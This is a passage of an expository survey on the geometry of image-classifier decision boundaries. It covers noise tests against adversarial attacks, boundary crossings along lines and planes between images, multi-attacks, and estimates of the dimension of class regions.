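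One of their examples shows how rough the rule can be for a single image. They added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and the network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the rule puts the poodle boundary 0.246 away, fairly close to the 0.189 at which an attack aimed at that label succeeded. But an attack that allowed any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, which is the L2 size of changing one colour channel of one pixel by six levels. If the indri boundary were flat, 38 percent of the noisy copies would have landed beyond it. Either the network often labelled the noisy copies "indri", or this boundary bends away from the photograph.

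Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. Among all sets of errors that noise hits equally often, a half-space (everything on one side of a plane) keeps the typical noisy copy farthest from an error. For any classifier that gets 1 percent of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies must therefore lie within 0.23 of an error. Raising that typical distance to 0.5 would require an error rate of at most three in ten million. The five networks they measured were already close to this limit, so they could become much more robust around noisy images only by making far fewer errors in noise. The theorem covers distances from the noisy copies, but the link between noise and distance for the clean photograph rests on the experiments.

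### Networks that look stable

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Oliver Sutton and colleagues treat this gap as a hazard, because a network can easily pass a noise test even when almost every image is very close to the decision boundary. They trained a small network on each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. The network for aeroplanes and cats labelled 95.2 percent of test pictures correctly.

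To attack a picture, they computed one gradient and moved along it, trying 256 step lengths up to an L2 size of 5. This fooled the network on 86 percent of the test pictures it had labelled correctly, with changes averaging 1.21 in L2 size. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each fooled picture, as they did with the photograph classifiers, but drew them from balls of four different sizes. In so many dimensions, nearly every random change is almost as long as its ball's radius.

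| Radius of the noise ball, compared with the attack | Test pictures with at least one flip in 2,000 tries |
|---|---|
| Same | 0.06% |
| 2 times | 0.06% |
| 5 times | 4.6% |
| 10 times | 32% |

The 0.06 percent represents a single picture. Across the 45 pairs, the last figure ranged from 5 to 59 percent. Even when a picture counts as flipped, most of the noise samples usually didn't change the classifier's answer. One cat picture needed an attack of L2 size 1.94, and noise ten times that size flipped it in 83 of 2,000 tries, or 4.15 percent. For one aeroplane picture, it was 4 of 2,000, or 0.2 percent. (The 2023 preprint misprints these rates as 0.0415 and 0.002 percent.) The noise on the cat picture was extreme, with a standard deviation of about 89 levels per channel. It pushed many values outside the range an image can hold, and the network received those values unclipped.

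These flips are rare, but far more common than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would allow. Sutton and colleagues proved that a random change from a ball of radius δ crosses a plane at distance ε with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), where n is the number of channels. For a CIFAR-10 picture and noise ten times as long as the attack, that is at most one in ten million per try. Over 2,000 tries, at most 0.02 percent of pictures should flip, but 32 percent did. The most likely reason is that an attack along a single gradient direction often misses the nearest boundary. The flat-boundary rule supports this, because it puts the boundary about 0.6 from the cat and 0.2 from the aeroplane, while the attacks needed 1.94 and 0.39. Boundaries that bend towards the picture would also make random flips more common.

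To explain how accuracy, fragility and stability in noise can occur together, they built a simple model. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the boundary is a plane midway between the two centres, a small distance (say, 0.05) from each. The balls overlap heavily, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre. Nearly every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary, and only about 0.05 from it. With 150,528 dimensions and points spread evenly through the balls, their formulas imply that a push of 0.07 straight at the boundary flips nearly every point, while random noise of length 2.5 flips at most about two in ten million.

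The effect depends on the small gap between the classes, which is enough to keep random tests from revealing the fragility. In a second model, the classes are two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, so typical points lie closer to the boundary as the number of dimensions grows. The distance that noise moves a point towards the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so noise flips the same share of points in any number of dimensions.

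### Where the two accounts differ

Ford's and Sutton's papers use the same geometry and would give nearly the same chance of crossing for the same plane and amount of noise. Much of their apparent disagreement comes from how they set the strength of the noise. Sutton and colleagues keep its total length fixed as the number of channels grows, so each channel gets less noise and flips become exponentially rare. Ford and colleagues keep σ fixed, so the chance doesn't depend on the number of channels. If the noise is ten times as long as r, a flat boundary lies 5.5 standard deviations away for a CIFAR-10 picture and 39 for a 224×224 photograph. For a 1 percent error rate, the noise must be about 24 times as long as r for the small picture and 167 times for the large one.

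Ford and colleagues treat errors in noise as a useful measure of how close the boundary is. Sutton and colleagues warn that finding no errors is falsely reassuring, and they extend this warning to methods that certify a classifier by adding noise. Both can be right, because a measured error rate of 1 percent gives much more information about the boundary's distance than no errors in 2,000 tries at a low noise level.

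### Does training with noise help?

The flat-boundary rule suggests that training on noisy pictures should help up to a point. When the boundary is within about two standard deviations of a training picture, the network misclassifies a noticeable share of the noisy copies, and training can push the boundary back. At three standard deviations the error rate is about 0.1 percent, so training has few mistakes left to correct. Noise of one level per channel would therefore do almost nothing, and noise strong enough to move the boundary far also hides much of the picture.

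Ford and colleagues trained networks with noise of up to σ = 0.4 and found that, on average, the boundary moved farther from the inputs and the networks tolerated more noise. Training on adversarial examples increased the distance to the boundary more than training with noise did, but improved noise tolerance less.

Sutton and colleagues got worse results when they tested nine of their class pairs with three strengths of training noise. In most cases, the share of pictures on which an attack could fool the classifier hardly fell. The strongest noise, which added up to the full brightness range to each channel, also reduced accuracy, for example from 95.8 to 74.6 percent for ships and trucks. But their attack could make changes of L2 size up to 5, which is very large for a CIFAR-10 picture, so its success rate could stay high even if the boundary moved.

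The average length of the successful attacks is more informative, but the results are mixed. For birds and cats, it rose from 0.37 without noise to 1.05 with the strongest noise, while accuracy fell from 85.2 to 76.4 percent. Compared with no noise, the average was shorter for all nine pairs with the weakest noise and longer for six with the strongest. Sutton and colleagues point out that some of the increase may come from the loss of accuracy, since pictures near the boundary are the first to be misclassified and then drop out of the average.

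The most favourable result comes from *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022), which used a controlled visual task and approximated training on unlimited data. Ordinary training left adversarial examples almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes. Training with Gaussian noise removed roughly 90 percent of these errors, and most of the rest were near the true boundary between the classes, on pictures that people also find hard. CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 pictures per class, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference from Sutton's results, but no experiment here separates the effect of more data from that of a simpler task.

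### What a noise test can show

A flip under noise shows that there is a wrong answer at a known distance from the image. A test without flips is much weaker evidence. If 2,000 noisy copies all keep the label, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the flip rate is 3 divided by 2,000, or 0.15 percent. A flat boundary would then have to be at least about three standard deviations away, or 0.3 for σ = 0.1. Showing that it is five standard deviations away would take about ten million copies. If the boundary isn't flat, the test gives no minimum distance, because a thin region of errors could reach almost to the image and take up too little volume for noise to hit.

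Noise tests are still useful for checking defences. Some defences make a network's gradients useless to an attacker without moving the boundary, so gradient attacks fail and the network looks robust. Noise tests don't use gradients, and Ford and colleagues report that they can distinguish these defences from ones that work. In the conference version of the paper, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) recommend error in noise as a measure that takes little enough computation to use on any proposed defence.

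Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, offer a more detailed measure of noise tolerance. For each noise level, they estimate an upper limit on the network's average test-set error that holds 95 percent of the time. They need only the network's outputs. For classifiers, they score the predicted probabilities, so the measure also captures a loss of confidence that leaves the label unchanged. They call the plot of this limit against the noise level a robustness curve.

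They tried this on a network that labels 97.9 percent of handwritten digits correctly, scaling the noise on each pixel to how much that pixel normally varies. The ceiling reached twice the noise-free error at a noise level of 0.15 when every pixel received noise, and at 0.46 when each pixel had a one-in-four chance of receiving it. Plotting the ceiling against the noise level can help someone who expects a noisy camera, but it reveals little about chosen changes because it averages over random directions and over the whole test set.

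Their overall ranking of five data sets also needs careful interpretation, because it compares the shapes of the curves but not their heights. A network that predicts cancer deaths ranks as the most robust, although its error doubles at a noise level of 0.055, a lower level than for any other network. A heart-disease network ranks fourth, although its error never doubles within the range tested.

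## What lies on the straight line between two images?

Attacks and noise tests stay close to one image, but a straight line from one photograph to another goes much farther. The points on the line between photographs x and y are (1 − t)x + ty, with t running from 0 to 1. A channel with the value 40 in x and 200 in y has the value 80 at t = 0.25, and the picture at t = 0.5 looks like a double exposure. If two 224×224 photographs differ by 64 levels in every channel, the line between them has an L2 length of about 97 (with pixel values scaled to 0–1), 64 times the length of a one-level change to every channel.

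Counting the decision boundaries on such lines helps show whether class regions are large or broken into many small fragments. If they were fragmented, a line this long would cross many boundaries.

### What continuity guarantees

Suppose the classifier labels x "cat" and y "dog". The cat score minus the highest of the other scores is a continuous function of t, the position along the line. It is positive at x and negative at y, so it must be zero somewhere in between. At the first such point, "cat" ties for the highest score with another class, which need not be "dog". Every straight line between differently labelled images therefore meets at least one decision boundary. If both images have the same label, the line need not meet one.

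Continuity also doesn't limit the number of crossings. The function s × sin(1/s), set to 0 at s = 0, is continuous but crosses zero infinitely often as s approaches 0. If one class's lead behaved like this near some point on the line, the label would switch infinitely often.

With only two classes, the label must change an odd number of times along the line if the two end images have different labels, and an even number of times if they have the same label. This rule fails with three or more classes, because going from "cat" to "truck" to "dog" takes two changes even though the end labels differ.

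### Why a ReLU network crosses only finitely often

In a ReLU network, the line between two images crosses a series of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of t, the fraction of the way from the first image to the second. A third class can appear between a cat and a dog even when every score is linear along the whole line. For example, if the cat score is 3 − 4t, the truck score is 2, and the dog score is 4t − 1, the network answers "cat" until t = 0.25, "truck" from there to 0.75, and "dog" after that.

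Within one piece, the difference between two classes' scores is a straight-line function, so it changes sign at most once. A class that loses the highest score therefore cannot regain it in that piece. With C classes, the label changes at most C − 1 times per piece, so a line with N pieces has at most N × (C − 1) changes.

N is also finite. The input to each unit in the first ReLU layer changes at a constant rate along the line, so the unit switches on or off at most once. A layer of 100 units can cut the line into at most 101 pieces. A second layer of 100 units can cut each piece into up to 101 smaller ones, which raises the limit to 10,201, and a third raises it to about a million.

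Real networks stay far below that limit because most units never switch along a given line. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur counted the pieces on lines from an all-black image to CIFAR-10 pictures. The averages for three networks were 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065. With ten classes, that many pieces would allow between 23,000 and 127,000 label changes, but studies that followed the label along lines between images mostly found one change or none.

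A straight line between two images crosses many linear pieces but few decision boundaries. At the edge of a piece, a unit switches on or off and the scores start to change at different rates, but the leading class usually stays the same. The changes in slope can still be large. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that on the short lines from images to their adversarial versions, the gradients differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 percent on average.

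They also found that training for robustness reduces the number of pieces. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network typically had 3.4 times as many pieces per unit of distance as one trained with DiffAI, a method designed to make robustness provable, and 1.5 times as many as one trained on adversarial examples. They couldn't tell whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or the other way round.

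Most vision transformers use smooth units instead of ReLUs, so they have no linear pieces to count. The number of crossings is still finite if the scores are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, as it does for exponentials. The difference between two analytic scores has only finitely many zeros on a line segment, unless the scores are equal all along it. But this argument doesn't give a number to replace N × (C − 1).

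### How to find the crossings

The simplest method is to run the network at evenly spaced points on the line and note where the label changes. This can miss short segments where the label is different. If the points are 1 percent of the line apart, a segment that covers 0.1 percent of the line has a 90 percent chance of falling between two of them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur studied a network for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They varied the distance to an approaching aircraft and recorded the network's advice. An exact calculation found a stretch of "strong left" inside a longer stretch of "weak left", but evenly spaced samples missed it.

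A Lipschitz constant can set a safe step length for searching the line. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L and the margin at some point is m, the label can't change within a distance of m/(√2 × L) from that point. The search can move that far, measure the margin again and repeat without skipping a boundary. The steps shrink near a boundary, so in practice the search has to step across once the margin is small enough, and that step can miss a very thin slice of another class.

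A loose limit on steepness also makes the steps tiny. With AlexNet's limit of 790,000 and a margin of 10 along the whole line, a line of length 97 would take almost 11 million steps.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, ExactLine, uses the structure of the network instead. It follows the line through one layer at a time:

1. A layer of weighted sums turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so it adds no breaks.
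2. For each ReLU, ExactLine compares the unit's input at the start of the segment, q, with its input at the end, r. If they have opposite signs, the unit switches at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. Max-pooling adds a break wherever a different number becomes the largest.
3. The breaks divide the segment into shorter ones. ExactLine sends each of these through the next layer and converts any new breaks into positions on the original line.
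4. After the last layer, every score is a straight-line function between neighbouring breaks. Its values at the breaks therefore determine it everywhere, and simple algebra gives the exact position of every tie.

The worked example is a tiny network that takes a loan applicant's age and income in thousands of dollars. One unit computes −1.7 × age + income + 3, the other computes 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3, and a ReLU follows each. The line runs from age 20 and income 30 to age 30 and income 50. The first unit's input rises from −1 to 2, so it switches on one third of the way along the line. The second unit's input falls from 4 to −2, so it switches off two thirds of the way along.

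The line therefore has three linear pieces. If the two outputs were the scores of two classes, they would be 0 and 4 at the start, 0 and 2 at the first break, 1 and 0 at the second, and 2 and 0 at the end. The scores tie only once, five ninths of the way along, so the three pieces contain one decision boundary.

ExactLine often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. An early version of *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports that large ImageNet networks took over an hour because of their very large max-pooling layers. *SplineCam* (2023) gives exact pictures of linear pieces and decision boundaries on two-dimensional slices.

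### Lines between ships and planes

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, followed lines through the input space of a 12-layer network that classifies CIFAR-10 images as ships or planes. The network's inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients rather than pixels. These coefficients are numbers that describe the light and dark patterns in a picture at several scales. The network labelled 84 percent of test pictures correctly.

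For most pairs of images, both images were far from the boundary and the line between them crossed it once. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also plotted five lines that they picked by hand to show atypical cases, and some of these crossed the boundary several times. Lines with several crossings were more common between test images than between training images.

Of all the straight lines between two correctly classified ships in the test set, 89 percent stayed entirely in the ship region. Even the ship with the fewest lines that stayed inside had 220 of them, and chains of these lines linked every pair of ships.

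Chains of straight lines between ship images show only that these images lie in one connected region. This isn't enough to establish their conclusion that the ship region is star-shaped. A star-shaped region contains at least one point from which the straight line to every other point in the region stays inside it.

This network is also an easy case because it has only two classes, so a line that leaves the ship region can only enter the plane region. In a network with 1,000 classes, the line could enter any of 999 other regions.

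### Paths that bend

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for paths between images with the same label in CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. Their algorithm first tries the straight line. If the line leaves the class region, the algorithm takes the midpoint and, if its label is wrong, makes the smallest change that corrects the label. It then repeats the process on each half of the path until all the sampled points have the right label.

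The experiment covered 1,000 pairs of images in each of three scenarios. In the first, both ends were ordinary photographs with the same label. In the second, one end was a photograph from another class, changed slightly so that the classifier gave it the same label as the other end. In the third, one end was a random image changed in the same way. The algorithm found a path in every case, and the paths were nearly straight.

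Fawzi and colleagues concluded that each class has a single connected region. Their results show that photographs, adversarial examples and altered noise often share one region, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. But the results can't rule out small separate regions elsewhere, and the algorithm checks only sampled points. The network's weakness to small chosen changes also makes a connecting path easier to find, because such a change can usually bring a midpoint that falls outside the region back into it.

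A connected region can still have holes, as a ring does. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) joined four images with the same label into a loop, using paths like Fawzi's. They then tried to fill the loop with a surface that stayed inside the region. They divided the surface into smaller and smaller patches and moved any corners that fell outside the region back into it. They stopped when every patch either had the right label at all its sampled points or had correctly labelled corners and was at most half a brightness level across.

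The procedure filled all 6,000 loops tested in six ImageNet classifiers, including the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. On an artificial region with a known hole, it correctly failed to fill the loop when the hole's radius was half a level or more, but it missed smaller holes. Of 8,450 more points checked on two of the finished surfaces, six had another label, so a surface that passes the test can still contain thin slices of other classes.

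A region without holes can still have an irregular shape. Fawzi and colleagues blended images that shared a label, in random proportions, and checked whether the blend kept that label. Blends of two images kept it about 80 percent of the time, but blends of five or more usually lost it. A convex region contains every blend of its points, so these regions are not convex.

The 80 percent figure is for single points. A line stays inside only if every point on it does, so at most about 80 percent of the lines can have stayed inside, and the claim that straight lines "overwhelmingly" do so is a little strong. Fawzi and colleagues also show a line between two images with the same label that passes through four other class regions. This can therefore happen in a network trained on photographs, but they chose the line as an illustration and don't report how common such lines are.

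### Why long lines cross so little

Straight lines between photographs are much longer than adversarial changes, yet many cross no decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the boundary curves. They found the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks, LeNet and NiN, and measured how sharply the boundary bends there in each direction. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few.

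The curved directions were largely the same from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected them from 100 training images for LeNet and found that the boundary was also strongly curved in these directions near 1,000 other images. Noise confined to the 200 most curved shared directions changed LeNet's answer much more often than noise that avoided them. For each kind of change, the table gives the share of its squared length that Fawzi and colleagues measured in these 200 directions, out of 3,072.

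| Change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 6% | 6% |
| Difference between two images | 1% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial change | 41% | 36% |

Random noise has about the expected share, since 200 is 6.5 percent of 3,072. The difference between two images has less than a sixth of that share. A line between two photographs therefore runs mostly in directions that hardly affect the network's output, while an adversarial change is concentrated in the sensitive ones. Such lines are a poor guide to worst-case changes, because a network could have very few boundary crossings on them and still have a boundary within one level of every photograph.

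Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, by contrast, describe the boundary as far from linear. They drew lines between pairs of points on the boundary. If the boundary were flat, the two classes' scores would stay tied all along these lines, but in their plots the scores moved well apart. This is compatible with the finding of Fawzi and colleagues, who measured curvature at single points, because a line between two boundary points can be long enough for slight bends to add up. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network also received only the 200 most informative coefficients of each picture, which may have removed many of the flat directions.

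### Planes through three images

A plane through three images shows more of the class regions than a line does. Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues used such planes in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022) to measure fragmentation, the number of separate patches of a single class on the plane. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the measurement in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024). They drew 500 planes, each through three CIFAR-10 training images of the same class, classified 2,500 evenly spaced points on each, and counted the patches.

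Mouton and colleagues did this for a series of convolutional networks of increasing width. As width increases, test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak comes near the width at which the network is just large enough to fit all its training images. It is much more pronounced when some training labels are wrong, so the team trained a second series with 10 percent of the labels randomly reassigned.

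The number of patches followed the test error closely. It peaked at about the same width and was higher for the networks trained with wrong labels. Somepalli and colleagues had found the same pattern and suggested that a network with barely enough capacity to fit its training data oscillates between the training points. Large weights alone don't explain the pattern, because Mouton and colleagues found no peak in the overall size of the weights at that width.

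Networks with more fragmentation also tend to have a larger gap between their performance on training images and on new images when their designs and training settings differ, though less reliably. Mouton and colleagues tested this on a public benchmark of trained networks. For four groups of networks held back for testing, the rank correlation between fragmentation and the gap averaged 0.54, ranging from 0.30 to 0.83. For one of the other groups it was −0.23. The share of the plane covered by classes other than that of the three images correlated more strongly with the gap, averaging 0.66. This suggests that the size of the patches assigned to other classes matters more than their number.

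These counts don't contradict the evidence for connected regions. A plane cutting across both arms of a horseshoe shows two separate patches of one connected object, and two patches of "cat" on a plane may likewise join outside that plane. The grid has only about 50 points along each side, so it can also miss thin patches.

*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) reports how the number of patches changed during training. For the transformer ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, the number rose while the network was memorising unusual training pictures and levelled off once it fitted nearly all of them. For the convolutional network ResNet-18, it barely changed on CIFAR-10 but rose in the same way on pictures of house numbers. The paper also cites a finding by Somepalli and colleagues that the regions of fully trained convolutional networks are less fragmented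 than those of transformers.

### Training on blended images

A training method called mixup uses points on these lines by blending two training pictures and training the network to give an equally blended answer, such as 70 percent "cat" and 30 percent "dog" at t = 0.3. If the network learned this perfectly, the cat score minus the dog score would be ln((1 − t)/t). This difference falls as t increases and is zero only at t = 0.5, so the line would cross exactly one boundary and no third class would appear.

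A real network only approximates these answers, and training covers only blends of training pictures. The method also does little to directly constrain how the network responds along the directions attackers use, if the differences between training pictures are as poorly aligned with the sensitive directions as they were for LeNet and NiN.

### How common are several crossings?

*Neural Expansion* (2026) followed straight lines from training images to test images that the network put in the same class. On handwritten digits, 89 percent of the lines kept the same label along their whole length for a fully connected network, and 96 percent did for a convolutional one. On small pictures of clothing, 88.5 percent did for a convolutional network. Retraining the fully connected network from different random starting points changed its result by about 0.2 percentage points.

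These high shares depend on the networks having learned real classes. When networks were trained on randomly assigned labels, only 17 to 24 percent of the lines kept their label. Untrained networks are a less useful comparison because they may give almost every image the same label. In Swaminathan and Akgün's work, one untrained network put all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images in a single class.

*Neural Expansion* also reports high shares for larger networks, including the transformers ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, but with only 20 test images per class. In the paper's example plots for handwritten digits, the lines that left their class often changed label more than once.

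Patches spanning several images leave the class region more often than lines do. Swaminathan and Akgün first tested the simplest patch between four images, with straight lines as its edges, before making any repairs. The share of patches that kept the label at every sampled point ranged from 6.5 percent for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network from 2016, to 41.5 percent for Swin-T, with ViT-B/16 at 27.9 percent.

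The newer designs, including the two transformers, did better here, although Somepalli and colleagues had found that transformers had more fragmented decision regions. The two results are hard to compare because the studies used different data sets and Swaminathan and Akgün used different images for each network.

A patch can fail even when most of its points have the right label. In CIFAR-100 networks, about 82 percent of the points on a typical patch had the right label, but in a separate sample from the same networks, only 4 percent of patches had it at every point. The result also depends on which images the lines connect. Swaminathan and Akgün joined the same four images in a different order, and for about one class in five this changed whether the simple patch stayed inside the class region.

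In the networks where researchers have checked whole lines, only a minority of lines between two images with the same label cross several boundaries. There is less evidence for images with different labels. Lines between ships and planes usually crossed one boundary, but that network had only two classes, so the lines could not pass through a third.

None of these studies counted crossings between differently labelled photographs in a network with hundreds of classes, where extra crossings seem more likely. The closest evidence comes from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which blended images' activity in a hidden layer of an Inception network instead of their pixels. Its example path between images of different classes passed through several other classes, and linear pieces were most densely packed in the middle of the path. But the path was an arc in the hidden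 layer, so it may not match any straight line between photographs.

The number of boundaries a line crosses can depend heavily on how the line is chosen. A researcher can search many pairs of images for a line that crosses several boundaries, as Fawzi and colleagues did for their picture, or optimise the endpoints so that the line passes through chosen classes.

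## How many class regions lie close to one image?

Most straight lines between photographs cross few decision boundaries, but a line can be designed to cross many. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) found a change P such that adding P, 2P, 3P, 4P and 5P to a small picture of an aeroplane produced five chosen ImageNet classes in order. Between these multiples, the classifier also gave the chosen classes. At a higher resolution, a picture of a container ship passed through ten classes in the same way. Another change was designed to make the classifier label a picture of a duck "nematode" at each of the change's first 60 multiples, and it did so up to about the 160th.

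Fort then designed whole planes. Adding two changes in different amounts to a picture of a biplane produces a grid of pictures. On one such grid, the two changes set the labels of 288 neighbouring pictures so that the points labelled "laptop" formed the letters AGI, the points labelled "turtle" formed a tortoise, and the rest were labelled "daisy".

If lines and planes through one image can be this flexible, very many class regions might lie around it. The best-known estimate of their number comes from attacking many images at once.

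### One change for 160 images

A multi-attack is a single change that sends each of many images to its own chosen class. Fort enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 pixels, assigned each a random target class, and attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The search for a multi-attack took 200 steps along the gradient of the loss averaged over all the images. It sent every image to its target in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches it missed some targets but hit more in total, probably because it favoured the easier images.

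Photographs weren't needed. Images of random noise with the same average brightness and spread were about as easy to redirect.

Fort turned this into a count with a toy model. Suppose N cells surround each image, and each cell belongs to one of C classes at random. A change that lands in some cell for each of n images hits all n targets with probability 1/Cⁿ, so finding one that works takes about Cⁿ cells to choose from:

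N ≈ Cⁿ

With 1,000 classes and 100 images, N is 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰. With 160 images it would be 10⁴⁸⁰.

The model assumes that all classes are equally common and that the cells around one image are unrelated to those around another. Its weakest assumption is that the number of different changes worth trying equals the number of cells around a single image.

Suppose the same pixel change is added to two images, and there are two classes. The first image's label depends only on how much the change brightens the left half of the picture, and the second's only on how much it brightens the right half. Different changes can then produce all four combinations of labels, although each image has only two class regions near it. With 100 images that each respond to a separate part of the picture, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The toy model would put that many regions around each image,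 when there are still only two.

Something similar is possible with 1,000 classes. To send an image to a chosen class, an attacker has to raise that class's score above 999 others. If the scores changed linearly near each image, and different images responded to unrelated directions, an attacker with 150,528 channels to adjust could set all 999 score differences to any values for about 150 images. This is close to 160, but probably by coincidence, since the attacker only needs to win each comparison, not set its exact value. Fort also found that the number of images grew roughly with the logarithm of the resolution, which this linear account doesn't predict. Still, the account shows that multi-attacks don't require 10³⁰⁰ regions around an image, and that about 1,000 could be enough, one for each class.

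If every choice of targets for 100 images worked as well as the random ones Fort tried, the 100 images together would have 10³⁰⁰ different combinations of answers.

Even at the highest resolution, the changes were also "still pretty large" in L-infinity size, according to Fort, compared with the usual limit of 8/255, or eight levels per channel. So even if the toy model were right, the count wouldn't apply to images that differ from a photograph by at most one level per channel.

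An appendix to *Multi-attacks* looks more directly at what surrounds a single image. Fort made 64 copies of one picture, added different random noise to each, and tried to move them into 64 different classes by applying the same change to every copy. With faint noise this failed, because the copies were nearly identical. They became as easy to separate as 64 unrelated pictures only when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.3, and by then the network gave the picture's original class almost no probability. So the independence that the toy model assumes appears only among pictures that are already far apart.

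A smaller figure, nearly 1,000 regions, has better support. Carlini and Wagner needed to change images by only about two and a half levels per channel, on average, to make Inception v3 choose even the least likely label. Other labels should mostly be easier to reach, so regions of nearly all 1,000 classes probably lie within a few levels of a typical photograph. The number of regions may be much higher, since one class could have several separate regions nearby, but no experiment here counts them.

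Fort concludes that a defender can't add all the misclassified neighbours of an image to the training set. This is true however many regions there are, because there are far too many pictures within one level of a single CIFAR-10 image to list.

### Boxes around one digit

Shu and colleagues sampled the surroundings of a single image more directly. They attacked LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, until they had at least 80 altered versions of one picture of a 1 that the network gave the same wrong label. They noted the range of values each pixel took across these versions, then built a box in which the pixels with the widest ranges could vary and the rest kept their original values. They drew 1,000 pictures from each box built this way.

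They gave these pictures to the attacked network and to nine copies with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The ten networks all had error rates between 1.2 and 3.5 percent on ordinary test digits, but they disagreed sharply on pictures inside the boxes.

| Attack and wrong label | Pixels varied | Errors, attacked network | Errors, nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|
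| One gradient-sign step, "2" | 375 | 91.5% | 0% for all |
| Basic iterative method, "7" | 380 | 78.2% | 0% for all |
| Momentum iterative method, "0" | 230 | 99.6% | 0 to 100% |
| NewtonFool, "2" | 60 | 0% | 0 to 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, "6" | 150 | 0% | 0 to 100% |
| Pointwise, "8" | 35 | 80.9% | 48 to 97% |

In two of the boxes, the attacked network made no errors, even though the boxes were defined using its own errors. Restoring the less variable pixels had evidently undone changes that the attack depended on. But some of the copies mislabelled nearly every picture in those two boxes.

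Shu and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement on CIFAR-10 with MobileNet, a compact convolutional network. In a box built from an aeroplane image that the attacked copy labelled "deer", that copy mislabelled every sample once about 200 values could vary, while another copy labelled them all correctly. Szegedy and co-authors had found that adversarial examples often fool separately trained networks. The box from the pointwise attack, which changes a few pixels drastically, fitted that finding, but several other boxes contained errors that appeared in only one or a few training runs. The regions near an image therefore depend partly on the random numbers that training started from.

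Shu and colleagues proposed sending a picture for further checks whenever retrained copies of the classifier disagree about it. They point out that this would miss errors that all the copies share.

They also describe the wrong regions as thin cracks around every image, and conjecture that all the cracks together have zero probability. The cracks are thin because the boxes hold most pixels fixed, but the wrong regions themselves have some volume because the scores are continuous.

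It's hard to tell how close these boxes are to the digit. Some of the distances in the paper are above 43, but two 28×28 images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can be at most 28 apart, so the distances must be on another scale. Counting the boxes doesn't give the number of regions either, because two boxes with the same wrong label may belong to one larger region.

### Measuring the dimension of a class

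In March 2026, researchers studied the size of each class region instead of the number of regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the part of the class region where the network's confidence in that class is above a chosen threshold, which was 80 percent in their ImageNet experiments.

To sample the set, they fill an image with independent random values between 0 and 1, then follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it reaches the threshold, keeping every value within that range. They repeat this to collect up to a million samples per class, from which they estimate the set's dimension in two ways.

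The first estimate is the participation ratio. It uses the variance of the samples along each of their principal directions, λ₁ to λ_D:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The second method uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In few dimensions the second neighbour tends to be farther away than the first, while in many dimensions the two distances are almost equal. The ratio of the second distance to the first is below 2 for half of all samples on a line, below 1.07 in ten dimensions and below 1.007 in a hundred. The method underestimates high dimensions because it would need exponentially more samples to be accurate.

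| Set of images | Participation ratio | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Photographs of one ImageNet class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

The nearest-neighbour method gave about 24 for the CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 150 for the most robust networks.

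For CLIP, the researchers estimated about 135,000 dimensions. The samples that CLIP confidently matched to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise to a person. As a control, they used a string of random letters as the description and again found confident matches that looked like noise, so the search doesn't depend on the class having a meaning.

The researchers call the gap between networks and photographs "exponential misalignment". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they infer that a network confidently labels exponentially many images as cats when a person would see no cat in them. On this view, adversarial examples occur because networks and people differ on which images show a cat across almost the whole space of images. It also implies that a defence could work only if it reduced the dimension of the network's classes to roughly that of human ones.

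### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with adversarial examples, the researchers model a class as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

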